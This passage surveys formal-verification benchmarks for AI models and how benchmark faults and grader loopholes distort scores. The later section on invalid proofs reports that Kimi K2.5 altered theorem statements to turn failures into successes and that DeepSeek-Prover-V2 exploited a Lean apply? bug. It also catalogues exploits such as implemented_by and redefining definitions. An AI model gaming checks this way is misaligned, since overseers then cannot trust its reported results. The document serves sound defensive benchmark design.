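A further example comes from sortedcontainers, a popular Python package for keeping data in order. Its reference code finds the place for a new value by binary search, which halves the range of possible positions at each step. A proof needs an invariant stating that the right position is always within the current range. GPT-5.5 instead searched from the start of the list. For numbers, the function would be:

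```lean
def position (x : Nat) : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | y :: ys => if y < x then position x ys + 1 else 0
```

Like `sortList`, this function suits a proof by induction. GPT-5.5 proved all 49 specifications with this approach, but only 24 with the reference code. For a list of a million numbers, however, the search may take a million steps instead of about 20.

These programs give correct results for every input the specifications cover, so they meet the benchmark's rules, and the proofs are genuine. Ye and colleagues count them as successes but acknowledge that a program like this can't replace the original. People use sortedcontainers largely because it is fast. Without munkres and sortedcontainers, GPT-5.5's score in code-and-proof mode would fall from 27 to 25, the same as in proof-only mode.

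They can reasonably count as proofs of correctness, but not as evidence that an agent can build a verified version of the package. A benchmark could separate the two by also running the finished code on large inputs with a time limit, or by putting running time into the specification. Lean can express and prove such limits, but someone has to decide how much time to count for each operation, and the original repositories don't include that information.

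*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a simple program as the specification and having an agent write a faster one, with a proof that both always return the same result. Agents produced faster versions with valid proofs for 156 of VERINA's 189 reference programs. The median speedup across all 189 was 12%, but some programs sped up far more. One program looked for the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying every combination of elements. The agent's version stores intermediate results in a table and runs more than 4,000 times as fast.

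This would probably work for sortedcontainers, though someone would still have to find the invariant for binary search. It would be harder for munkres, because proving that the Hungarian algorithm matches the exhaustive search requires proving that the algorithm is optimal, which no agent managed in proof-only mode. The two programs may also return different assignments when several tie for the lowest cost, so the proof would have to show only that their answers have the same cost.

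## When the model must write the specification: SWE-Proof and VeriBench

Vero gives the agent its specifications, but SWE-Proof and VeriBench require the model to write them too. SWE-Proof provides bug reports for real Python projects to work from, and VeriBench provides Python source code. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications that passed SWE-Proof's audit for only 56% of the bug reports. The top-scoring agent on VeriBench covered only about a tenth of the reference theorems.

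These scores are also less certain than scores for proofs, because a kernel can't check whether a theorem is the intended one. Grading therefore requires comparing the specification with a reference, using a judge, or auditing for wrong programs that the specification would accept, and any of these methods can give the wrong result.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often models write the wrong specification. They gave three models 903 buggy C programs, each with a description of what the program should do, and asked for specifications that Frama-C could check, without mentioning that the code was wrong. A buggy program should fail verification against a faithful specification, because it doesn't do what the description requires. Each model wrote a specification that the study classed as faithful for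 only about a quarter of the programs. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the buggy program passed verification. In 74 of these cases the specification was too weak to expose the bug, and in the other 111 the model had copied the bug into it.

### From bug reports to specifications

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) starts from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with a description of the problem, the code before the fix, the developers' fix and a set of hidden tests. The median fix adds only four lines and removes two.

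Verifying a whole project such as the web framework Django would be far too much work, so Ma and colleagues model only the functions that matter for the fix. For each issue, agents that can see the developers' fix and the hidden tests write four things:

- a specification of the correct behavior
- a reference implementation, which must verify
- a version with the original bug, which must fail to verify
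- axioms about unchanged functions that the new code calls, if the proof needs them

They do this separately for three verifiers. Nagini uses a solver to check Python code annotated with contracts and loop invariants. Velvet, a small language inside Lean for programs with loops and changing variables, also uses a solver. The third is ordinary Lean, where an agent writes the proof and the kernel checks it. For comparison, they also do this in structured English, which no tool can verify.

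When Django deletes an object from a database, it should also clear the object's identifier in memory. In one of the simplest issues, a shortcut in the code skipped this step, and the fix is a single line. The Velvet specification requires that the identifier is empty afterwards and that the reported number of deleted rows is unchanged. The Nagini specification also requires that the program sends exactly one delete command, and that the object stays as it was if the database refuses the deletion.

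A reference specification has to accept correct programs and reject wrong ones, and Ma and colleagues test both. They change one operator at a time in the reference implementation and check that the verifier rejects the resulting programs, called *mutants*. The verifier must reject at least 80% of the mutants for each specification, and it rejected about 99% overall. Other agents, which haven't seen the fix, try to write wrong programs that verify. An early Nagini specification for the Django issue accepted two of these programs. One ignored the count that the delete command returned and looked the number up in the database, which in reality takes an extra query. The agents then rewrote the specification so that a program can't read that number.

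To check against the real code, the pipeline also ran the reference implementations and the repaired Python functions on about 130 million inputs, finding no differences, and tested the axioms on the functions they describe. These are tests rather than proofs, and people inspected only some of the tasks by hand. The reference specifications are therefore mostly the work of language models, checked by tools and other language models.

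In the strictest version of the test, the model submits a verified implementation and an ordinary Python patch. The proof covers only the implementation. Hidden tests check the patch, and three language-model judges decide whether the patch does the same thing as the implementation.

### A correct specification helps, but Claude's own does not

The table shows how Claude Opus 4.8 did on the 500 issues. A range covers the three verifiers.

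| What Claude had besides the issue and the code | Passed hidden tests | Also passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% | not tested |
| The formal reference specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |
| The structured English specification | 97.8% | 80.0% |

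With nothing extra, Claude wrote 425 patches that passed the hidden tests. An agent then searched for inputs on which these patches behave differently from the developers' fix, and found some for 134 of them. Ma and colleagues describe this as about a quarter of the test-passing patches, but 134 is 26.8% of all 500 issues and 31.5% of the 425 patches. (One appendix states that nobody ran this check, although the main results include it. A similar check on patches that Claude wrote along with its own English requirements also found problems in about 30%.)

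The formal reference specification raised the average from 85.0% to 95.1%. Some of the gain comes from knowing where to make the change, since a specification shows which functions matter. The function and file names alone raised the score to 88.2% in the main results, and to about 92% on average in four runs that an appendix reports. The description of the correct behavior accounts for the remaining four to seven percentage points.

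Structured English helped at least as much on the hidden tests, so this gain doesn't seem to depend on formal proof. Ma and colleagues argue that the advantage of a formal specification appears under the stricter check, which lowers the average by only 0.9 points, compared with 17.8 for English. But that check was different for each type of specification. With a formal one, Claude had to supply a verified implementation that the judges considered equivalent to the patch, while with an English one, an agent searched for inputs that break the patch. No one ran that search on the patches Claude wrote with formal specifications, so some of those might fail it too.

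Writing its own specification didn't improve Claude's results, although with Nagini it more than doubled the number of tokens Claude read. Proofs weren't the obstacle, since when Claude had to write only a specification and an implementation that meets it, the implementation verified almost every time.

The problem was the quality of the specifications. Three judges, which could run the verifier and the project's code, accepted 46% of the specifications in Nagini, 60% in Velvet and 61% in Lean, an average of 56%. The most common fault was incompleteness: 43% of the specifications didn't cover everything the issue required. Chance also had a large effect on the results. In four Nagini runs on the same issues, Claude passed 24% of the issues every time, failed 28% every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

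Claude's specifications failed the audit 92% of the time when its patch failed the hidden tests, compared with 51% when the patch passed. The judges saw neither the patch nor its test result. Hard issues may lead to both bad specifications and bad patches, so this correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. Claude also often fixed a bug without correctly specifying the fix, since about half of its successful patches came with a faulty specification.

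A reference specification may help only with small fixes. Ma and colleagues repeated the test on 242 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes about 146 lines. Claude resolved 61.2% with nothing extra and 56% to 60% with a formal reference specification. They suggest that the specification covers only the core of a large change and draws attention away from the rest. The broader English specifications raised the score to 73.1%.

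### One issue: a year that is too large

A Django form can let people choose a date with separate menus for the year, month and day. Someone who bypassed the menus and sent the year 1234567821345678 could crash the program. In simplified form, the code was:

```python
try:
    chosen = date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
except ValueError:
    return f"{year or 0}-{month or 0}-{day or 0}"
```

Python raises a `ValueError` for a date that doesn't exist, such as February 30. The code catches this error and returns the numbers as text. A huge year raises an `OverflowError` instead, which the code doesn't catch. Claude's patch handled both errors the same way, but the developers made the code return "0-0-0" for an `OverflowError`.

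| Input | Developers' fix | Claude's patch |
|---|---|---|
| February 3, 2017 | the formatted date | the formatted date |
| February 30, 2017 | "2017-2-30" | "2017-2-30" |
| January 1, 1234567821345678 | "0-0-0" | "1234567821345678-1-1" |

Claude wrote its specification in Nagini. The central idea would look like this in Lean:

```lean
inductive Outcome where
  | formattedDate
  | fallback

def widgetSpec (accepted : Bool) (result : Outcome) : Prop :=
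  (accepted = true → result = .formattedDate) ∧
  (accepted = false → result = .fallback)
```

The specification requires the program to return the date in the usual format if Python accepts it, and some fallback otherwise. The original code violates this specification because it crashes on a huge year. Claude's implementation passed verification on the first attempt. But the specification treats the last two rows of the table as one case, so it allows both Claude's patch and the developers' fix. A faithful version needs a third outcome to separate those rows.

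Claude tried the patch on the huge year before submitting it. The program printed "1234567821345678-1-1", and Claude took this as a sign that the bug was gone. The patch then failed the hidden tests. In a separate run, Claude wrote only a specification for this issue, and all three judges rejected it for the same omission.

Sometimes the bug report doesn't contain enough information to write the right specification. In an issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a function returned a list of probability thresholds whose first value could exceed 1. The reporter suggested capping the values at 1, but the developers set the first threshold to infinity, and the hidden tests require infinity. The reference specification therefore has to include a value that isn't in the report. Ma and colleagues mark between 11 and 37 of the 500 issues as cases like this, depending on the verifier.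 A model that follows the report on these issues will fail, and a model given the reference specification has an unfair advantage.

### VeriBench: from Python to a complete Lean file

In SWE-Proof, the model writes a specification as a step towards repairing a program. Stanford's *VeriBench* instead starts from a finished Python program, and the model must write a complete Lean file with tests, specifications, theorems, proofs and a translation of the code. Its 884 tasks include textbook algorithms, functions from Python's standard library and code with security flaws.

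The reference file for binary search is an example of a full answer. It has a Lean version of the program, some tests, and the precondition that the list is sorted. One theorem states that if the program returns a position, the target is there. Another states that if the target is in the list, the program finds it. Without the second theorem, a program that always reports "not found" would be acceptable. The file also has a second implementation in a more step-by-step style, and a theorem that the two implementations always agree.

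OpenAI's o3 wrote the first draft of each reference file, and a person then reviewed it. The reviewers often found the same theorem twice under different names, or theorems that are true of any program. It isn't clear how many of the reference theorems have proofs. VeriBench reports that all of them do, but also gives a "remaining sorry rate" of about 0.57 for the reference files, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A reference theorem without a proof could be false, and a model would then lose credit for leaving it out.

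The score combines whether the file compiles, how many theorems have complete proofs, and how much of the reference specification the theorems cover. A low result on any of these keeps the total low, so a file full of `sorry` scores poorly even if it compiles.

Coverage is the hardest part to measure, because the same property can be stated in many ways. One file might define a sorted list by comparing neighboring elements, and another by comparing every pair of positions. An exact comparison would treat these as different theorems. VeriBench therefore has a language model estimate how much of the reference the answer covers.

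To test whether a model can do this reliably, the developers gave people and GPT-5.3-Codex the same instructions and compared their scores. The correlation was about 0.61, so the model's scores account for roughly 37% of the variation in the human ones. Agreement on the ranking of answers was weaker. Stanford describes this check as separate from the judge that produced the published coverage scores, so that judge's accuracy is even less certain.

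| Agent or model | Files that compile | Theorems proved | Reference covered | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23.7% | 10.2% | 0.289 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11.4% | 9.8% | 0.224 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, baseline | 31.0% | 28.2% | 10.5% | 0.209 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 20.6% | 4.3% | 15.6% | 0.111 |
| Leanstral v2 | 29.2% | 6.5% | 5.8% | 0.103 |

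Claude Code got every file to compile, while the baseline with the same model managed only 31%, but its coverage was no better. Lean's error messages can help an agent fix its syntax, but they don't show that a theorem is missing. The judge is too imprecise for small differences in coverage to mean much. The consistently low coverage is more informative, though it may be partly due to models choosing different useful theorems from the reviewers. The results also leave out newer models such as Fable 5.

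The security tasks include a pair of functions that copy data into a buffer. Only the safe version first checks that the data fits. The key theorem is that whenever the safe version succeeds, the source is no longer than the destination. An answer that omits this theorem and describes only the copied data does not capture the difference between the two functions.

### Four ways to compare specifications

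**Matching text** is the simplest method and the least useful. Ma and colleagues looked at 2,000 submissions in which Claude received a Nagini specification and had to prove an implementation against it. Only one submission repeated the specification character for character. In the others, Claude had added comments, renamed variables or changed the layout. But 1,999 submissions kept every condition, so text matching would have wrongly rejected almost all of them.

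**Two-way implication** means proving that the model's specification and the reference imply each other. CLEVER uses this method, and a successful proof is very strong evidence. But two acceptable specifications don't have to be equivalent. For the Django deletion issue, a specification that requires exactly one delete command is stricter than one that doesn't constrain the number of commands. Ma and colleagues accepted specifications of both kinds, in different languages, and an equivalence test would reject one if the other were the reference. The method also depends on the reference being right, and CLEVER's references are often wrong.

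**Rejecting mutants** tests whether a specification is strong enough to rule out small mistakes. The test can fail a correct specification or pass a weak one, as the sorting function from the first section shows. Replacing `≤` with `<` in `insertInto` changes only where the function puts a number relative to equal numbers, so the output is the same. A correct specification must accept this mutant, so it would fail if the grader required it to reject every mutant. Replacing `≤` with `=`, `≠`, `>` or `≥` makes the output unsorted for some lists. The weak specification "the output is sorted" rejects all four of these mutants, but it still accepts a function that always returns the empty list.

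A model judge can recognize different ways of expressing the same requirement, but it can also mistake a correct program for a wrong one. One of the agents attacking the Django specification wrote a program that clears the identifier first and restores it if the database rejects the deletion. The agent meant the program to be wrong, and it verified, so the specification seemed too weak. But when Ma and colleagues turned the program into a real patch, it passed all the hidden tests. The program was correct, and a grader that relied on the agent's judgment would have marked down a good specification.

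Using several judges can reduce such errors, but they may all miss the same problems. In SWE-Proof's audit of Claude's Nagini specifications, the three judges agreed on 82% and split two to one on the rest.

### Is the specification wrong, or is the prover too weak?

The usual way to validate a specification is to prove that a correct program meets it, which requires a strong prover. But measuring a prover requires specifications that are known to be valid. If a proof attempt fails, the specification may be wrong or the prover may be too weak.

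Wang and colleagues give an example with a correct program that counts the cells in a diamond shape. The first diamond is a single cell, and each later one adds every cell that shares a side with the previous diamond. The program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the specification, and Frama-C verified the program immediately. When it also saw the description, it defined the count step by step:

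```
count(1) = 1
count(n) = count(n - 1) + 4(n - 1)    for n > 1
```

This specification is closer to the description, and the formula follows from it by a short induction. But the solvers couldn't do the induction, so verification failed. Judged only by whether verification succeeds, the copied formula looks like the better specification.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, call this problem "evaluation duality" and address it by holding one side fixed. Experts wrote and reviewed Rocq specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems, and six models tried to prove facts about them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, so the researchers used it as the prover for testing model-written specifications.

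They also made the proofs easier by testing each specification on particular inputs and outputs. For example, one problem is to sort the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others where they are. For the list [5, 1, 4, 2], the right output is [2, 1, 4, 5], and the prover must show that the specification accepts it. The prover also tries to show that the specification accepts a wrong output, such as the unchanged list. If it succeeds, the specification is too weak. For instance, a specification that doesn't require sorting would accept the unchanged list. The wrong outputs come from mutants of the original programs, ten for each problem.

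Gemini's specifications passed all the tests for 28.05% of the problems, GPT-5's for 15.24%, Claude Opus 4.5's for 14.63% and DeepSeek-V3.1's for 1.22%. These results separate the models much better than the full CLEVER task did in 2025, when no model completed it for more than one problem.

The prover still has a large effect on these scores. When Gemini tested the experts' own specifications, only 30.49% passed on all the correct outputs. The practical maximum was therefore closer to 30% than to 100%. Gemini's score of 28.05% is almost as good as the experts' result, and doesn't mean that the other 72% of its specifications were wrong.

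The tests on wrong outputs also made no difference to the scores, because every specification that accepted all the correct outputs passed them too. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that such specifications are usually precise enough. But a specification that accepts every output would pass the first stage, so the second stage has to catch it. The second stage has only ten examples per problem, and no proof confirms Gemini's judgment that a specification rejects a wrong output.

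Fixing the specifications therefore helps to choose a prover, but a failed proof remains ambiguous. A refutation, which proves that a specification rejects a correct output, would show that the specification is at fault. Stronger provers should find more such refutations and leave fewer cases undecided.

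## False statements and invalid proofs: an audit of Lean benchmarks

A benchmark score can be wrong even when proofs are machine-checked, because the statement may be false or may not mean what it should, or the grader may accept an invalid proof. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for both faulty statements and invalid proofs in five widely used Lean benchmarks. All five are about mathematics, but benchmarks for software have the same faults. For example, about half of the reference specifications in CLEVER are faulty.

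### From an informal problem to a score

A task in these benchmarks goes through five steps:

1. Someone takes a problem from a textbook, a contest or another source.
2. A person or a language model translates it into a Lean statement.
3. A model writes a proof.
4. Lean's kernel accepts or rejects the proof.
5. The harness counts the accepted proofs and reports a percentage.

The kernel guarantees only the fourth step, that the proof establishes the Lean statement. It doesn't check the translation, the harness or the original problem. For example, a ProverBench task states that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n, where u is y − 2x. The source swaps x and u, so even a perfect translation would be false. The solution x = 0, y = 1 makes the left side √3, which isn't a power of 2 + √3.

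### What the 4,833 findings count

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for common mistakes. One of these checkers looks for subtractions `a - b` of natural numbers and reports those for which it fails to prove, from the theorem's assumptions, that `b` is no larger than `a`. Other checkers try small numbers as counterexamples or try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions.

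The checkers produced 4,833 findings on 13 variants of the five benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems in total. The paper classes 398 of these findings as mechanically certified defects, such as counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and axioms that shouldn't be there.

Dividing these numbers by 10,318 would not give error rates, because the same faulty statement can count several times. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of one benchmark, miniF2F, and two of those seven contain the same statements and have 74 findings each. One statement can also produce several findings.

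Most findings are only warnings. The team checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, and 13 were false alarms, because the theorem ruled out the bad case in a way that the checker didn't recognize. Half of the certified defects, 199, are axioms in ProverBench, and not all of these are false. One correctly states that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1, but a benchmark shouldn't give a prover unproved facts.

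The checkers also miss many errors because they can't compare a Lean statement with the original problem. The team tested whether language models could make this comparison, using 92 problems with known errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its reports were correct. The model could help people decide what to read first, but someone still has to check every report.

### Statements that went wrong in translation

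A CombiBench task shows what a missing assumption can do. The original contest problem has 997 points in a plane and colors the midpoint of every pair red. The task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version was:

```lean
theorem apmo_1991_p2 (points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) :
    (red_points points).card ≥ 1991 := by
  sorry
```

Here `points` gives the coordinates of 997 points, but nothing requires them to be distinct. If they are all the same, there is only one midpoint, so the theorem is false. The corrected version assumes that the points are distinct. It also fixes a second mistake by no longer counting the midpoint of each point with itself. If the points were distinct but these midpoints were still counted, there would always be at least 1,993 red points, and the theorem would be slightly too easy.

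Some missing assumptions do not matter. The paper's main example is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version leaves out the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the theorem needs this condition, but the more general Lean version is still provable because every subspace of any vector space has a complement.

In another CombiBench task, contradictory assumptions made the statement vacuous. The task is about an infinite word whose pattern repeats every `N` letters, where `N` is the smallest such number. An early version had these assumptions, in slightly simplified form:

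```lean
(hN   : 2 ^ n < N)
(hW   : Function.Periodic W N)
(hmin : ∀ M < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W M)
```

The last line is meant to ensure that no smaller number is a period. But it includes `M = 0`, and moving any word by zero letters leaves it unchanged, so 0 is always a period in Lean and the assumptions contradict each other. A model found this contradiction and "proved" the theorem in a few lines without any argument about words. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the mistake was in the statement, which should have required `M` to be greater than zero.

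Arithmetic causes many of the other errors. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. One task is to show that, for t from 1 to 6, t² − 12t + 180 equals 160 exactly when t is 2. In ordinary arithmetic, t = 2 gives 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But the Lean version makes `t` a natural number, so 4 − 24 becomes 0, the total is 180 and the theorem is false.

Lean's subtraction on natural numbers, which gives 0 in place of a negative result, reverses the answer to a FormalMath task. The task compares the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 with the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, the second set contains the first, as setting b = a + 2 shows, and also contains 1. In Lean, the second expression gives 5 for every b from 1 to 4, then 10, 17 and so on. The first set contains all of these values and also 2, so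 the theorem, which states that the second set contains the first, is false in Lean.

Division can cause similar errors. In Lean, dividing natural numbers drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 for every n below 9. A task that asks for the smallest n with 1/2 < n/9 has the answer 5, but the answer to the Lean version would be 9. Lean also defines division by zero as zero. One exercise uses the weights 1, 2, 3 and so on, but its Lean version numbers the terms from 0, so the first term has weight 0 and dividing by that weight gives 0. With one term and both variables equal to 1, the inequality to prove becomes 1 ≤ 0.

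### Faults can lower or raise a score

Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 tasks with certified faults and ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B on both the original and corrected versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were impossible to prove. After the corrections, DeepSeek solved three and Kimina solved two.

The provers were bound to score zero on the 20 faulty tasks, so their results after correction are more informative. They solved only two or three of the corrected tasks, so they had lost few successes to the faults. A prover that could solve nearly all the corrected tasks would lose almost 20. False statements therefore lower the scores of the strongest systems most, unless the benchmark gives credit for refutations.

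Statements that are too weak raise scores instead. One olympiad problem in miniF2F is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Several versions of the Lean task include only the inequality, so a model gets full credit without determining when equality holds. ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, strengthens some of the weak statements, which lowered the pass rates of the provers that the team tested. If a benchmark has both kinds of fault, their effects can partly cancel out, and the overall score may look reasonable even though many individual results are wrong.

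### Faulty specifications in CLEVER and VERINA

Software specifications go wrong in the same ways. When Sosso and colleagues ran their three coding agents on CLEVER, they also asked the agents to say when a task seemed impossible or wrong. They compiled their list of faults from Claude's runs and inspected these by hand. CLEVER's creators reviewed the 80 faulty reference specifications on the list and accepted every one. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, whose results played no part in compiling the list, together flagged 77 of the 81 faulty tasks. (The extra task has a faulty helper function.)

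In 48 of the 80 specifications, the author made a mistake in expressing the idea in Lean. The most common one, in 15 specifications, was to write "and" instead of "if". For a task about 2^n modulo p, the difference is roughly this:

```lean
0 < p ∧ result = 2 ^ n % p    -- what the specification required
0 < p → result = 2 ^ n % p    -- what it should have required
```

The first line requires `p` to be positive, but `p` is an input, so every program violates the specification when `p` is 0. The second line constrains the program only when `p` is positive. Missing parentheses caused another 12 faults. In a task about swapping upper and lower case, they left the specification so weak that a program could satisfy it by returning its input unchanged.

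Other specifications describe the wrong task. One specifies decryption when the task is encryption, and another specifies the smallest prime when the task is to find the largest. For two other tasks, proving correctness would require settling a famous question in number theory, such as the Collatz conjecture.

Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 faulty tasks, so a successful proof does not show that a task is free of these faults. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 tasks whose fault weakens the specification, and on 21 of the other 64.

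CLEVER's equivalence test also has a loophole. It requires a proof that any program meets the model's specification on all inputs exactly when it meets the reference specification on all inputs. If no program can meet either specification, the two count as equivalent regardless of their content, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a program that meets each specification, or comparing the two specifications input by input.

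Random testing finds some faults with much less effort. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) used the test cases that come with each benchmark to check that the specification accepts the right output, then searched for other outputs that it accepts. Suppose a function must report whether an array is a rotated sorted list, but the specification only requires a "true" answer to be correct. For the input [1, 2, 3], the search finds that the specification also accepts "false", so a program that always returns false would pass.

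With these tests, they found 18 problems in CLEVER and 13 in VERINA. The VERINA run took nine minutes on a laptop. Using the prover Aristotle to compare specifications took about eight hours and brought the VERINA total to 16. Most of the problems, 12 of the 16 in VERINA and 16 of the 18 in CLEVER, were specifications that accept wrong outputs.

Fourteen of the 18 CLEVER problems found by testing are also on Sosso and colleagues' list, but testing missed most of the 80 on that list. The search assumes that each input has only one right output, and it uses only the inputs in the benchmark's tests, while many of CLEVER's faults involve unusual inputs such as an empty string. Thakur and colleagues also deliberately wrote specifications that Lean can't evaluate by running them, which probably makes testing harder.

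Refutations reveal a different set of faults. Aristotle refuted 23 VERINA theorems, which shows that the program and the specification disagree but not which one is wrong. *WybeCoder* (2026) lets agents prove that no program could meet a specification and reports 12 such proofs for VERINA, so the specification must be at fault in those 12 tasks. Vero's audit, described earlier, accepts both kinds of proof.

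The harness can also produce false failures. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) reexamined 469 cases in which model-written specifications for VERINA tasks had not passed their tests. In 357 of them, the record showed an error in the harness. A harness should therefore record "could not be tested" separately from "wrong".

### How a grader can accept an invalid proof

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit weaknesses in the system. A benchmark needs protection against both. Training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards the use of loopholes, so a model can use one without intending any harm.

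The simplest loophole is to edit the statement. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi K2.5 often added an assumption to the theorem or rewrote a fixed specification, so some of its failures counted as successes. Sosso and colleagues added a check that restores the original text and makes the agent continue.

A theorem's meaning depends on other definitions, so a grader can't just check that the theorem's text is unchanged. If a sorting benchmark defined its own property `IsSorted`, an answer could redefine it to be true of every list without changing the theorem. The grader must also check that every definition the statement uses is unchanged, or copy only the proof into a clean version of the task, as Vero does.

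Added axioms and leftover placeholders are easier to catch. Most Lean benchmarks can use an *axiom allowlist*, which rejects any proof that depends on axioms other than the three standard ones used by Lean's mathematics library. The same check catches proofs that depend on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. This matters even when the `sorry` is in the benchmark's own files, because Lean lets later proofs cite the unproved theorem as if it were proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend writing open problems with `proof_wanted`, which records a statement without letting other proofs use it.

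Proofs can also bypass the kernel by using compiled code. The tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by compiling a test, running it and accepting the result. This is fast, but the proof depends on Lean's whole compiler being correct, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. The tactic adds an extra axiom to the proof, so a strict axiom allowlist rejects it.

The allowlist doesn't help if the proof is valid but the computer runs a different program. Here is the sorting function from the first section with one line added:

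```lean
@[implemented_by alwaysEmpty]
def sortList : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | y :: ys => insertInto y (sortList ys)
```

The proof that `sortList` sorts is still valid because the kernel uses the definition below the first line. But the first line makes the compiled program run `alwaysEmpty` instead, so it returns an empty list for every input.

A related trick is to define the program as "some output that meets the specification". Lean's axiom of choice allows this once someone has proved that a suitable output exists, and the allowlist normally includes that axiom. The definition contains no algorithm, but `implemented_by` can attach unrelated code that makes it seem to run. Ye and colleagues use fixed rules and a language-model judge to search for this combination in Vero. SafeVerify, another proof checker, rejects functions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, which might never finish.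 But according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it doesn't check for `implemented_by`, so a benchmark has to search the source code for `implemented_by` separately.

### The "apply?" fault

Sometimes the proof assistant itself has a bug. The tactic `apply?` searches Lean's library for a theorem that would finish the current step. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, it could insert a hidden placeholder without reporting an error. Lean normally warns about placeholders when it adds a finished theorem to its records. But if the proof also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean stopped before adding the theorem and gave no warning. A harness that checked only for error messages and the word `sorry` would count the task as solved.

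At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 benefited from this bug, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench, a set of university contest problems. One of them was supposed to show that a certain block in an n-by-n matrix has at most n entries. The model converted the numbers to another type, which caused the type error, and used `apply?` for the inequality it had to prove. The kernel never received the theorem, so this was not a kernel error.

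The defence is to check that the finished theorem exists and to send it through the kernel again. Looking for error messages isn't enough.

### Comparator and second kernels

Comparator, the program that Ganguly and colleagues use to check EasyProver's proofs, combines most of these defences for Lean. The benchmark supplies one file with the statement and the model supplies another with the proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool then works as follows:

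1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what the submitted code can do to the computer.
2. It exports the results and checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both.
3. It checks the proof's axioms against the allowlist.
4. It runs the submitted proofs through the kernel again.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator doesn't address the `apply?` fault. But Comparator is meant to ensure that each listed theorem is present, has the right statement and has passed the kernel, so it should reject a file that lacks the theorem.

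Comparator's guarantee holds only if the statement file and everything it imports are trustworthy, and the grader hasn't already compiled the model's file. Lean files can run programs during compilation, so compiling the model's file first might alter the task.

When a task requires a program as well as a proof, a person or another checker has to look at the program's definition. Comparator can check that the program has the right name and type, but not that it is a sensible answer. Its documentation gives the example of a task to decide whether a conjecture is true. A solver could define the verdict as the conjecture itself, then prove the two equivalent without determining whether the conjecture is true.

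Comparator also relies on Lean's kernel, and the kernel bug that Lean fixed in July 2026 could be exploited even under Comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Checking proofs with a second kernel reduces the risk from such bugs. Comparator can also run nanoda, a separately written checker that did not have this bug, and the benchmark in Reservoir's *lean eval* uses both checkers. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another checker, which is written in Lean itself and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original kernel, an acceptable slowdown for grading a benchmark.

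Checking a proof with two kernels is not a complete defence, because an attacker can exploit a different bug in each. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the July bug, built a single proof that exploited both it and a different bug in nanoda. Developers have fixed both bugs.

### The same rules for Dafny and Verus

A HOL Light grader can catch added assumptions by comparing the axioms before and after an answer, as s2n-bignum-bench does. Dafny and Verus have no small kernel, so their graders depend more on restricting what an answer may contain. The table lists the main features to forbid in an answer or check by hand.

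| What an answer might do | Lean | Dafny | Verus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a claim unproved | `sorry` | `assume`, or a lemma without a body | `assume`, `admit` |
| Have the tool trust code without checking it | `implemented_by`, `extern` | `{:verify false}`, `{:extern}` | `external_body` |
| Avoid proving that the program ends | `partial`, `unsafe` | `decreases *` | an attribute that turns off the termination check |
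| Make the task easier | Change the theorem or its definitions | Change a contract or a function it uses | Change a contract or a function it uses |

The third row matters because a postcondition applies only when a method returns. If a Dafny method is allowed to run forever, an endless loop satisfies any postcondition.

Searching the text for these words is a weak check because it might reject a harmless comment that contains "assume" and would miss changes to a function that the contract uses. It is safer to parse the answer, compare the contracts and their helper functions with the originals, and run the verifier again in a clean copy of the task. The original task may legitimately contain some of these features, for example to describe an outside library, so the grader should look for ones that the answer added.

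A second solver would help catch solver bugs but not errors in the translation into formulas, because both solvers would receive the same wrong formulas. No common tool does for Dafny or Verus what nanoda does for Lean.

### New versions and corrections

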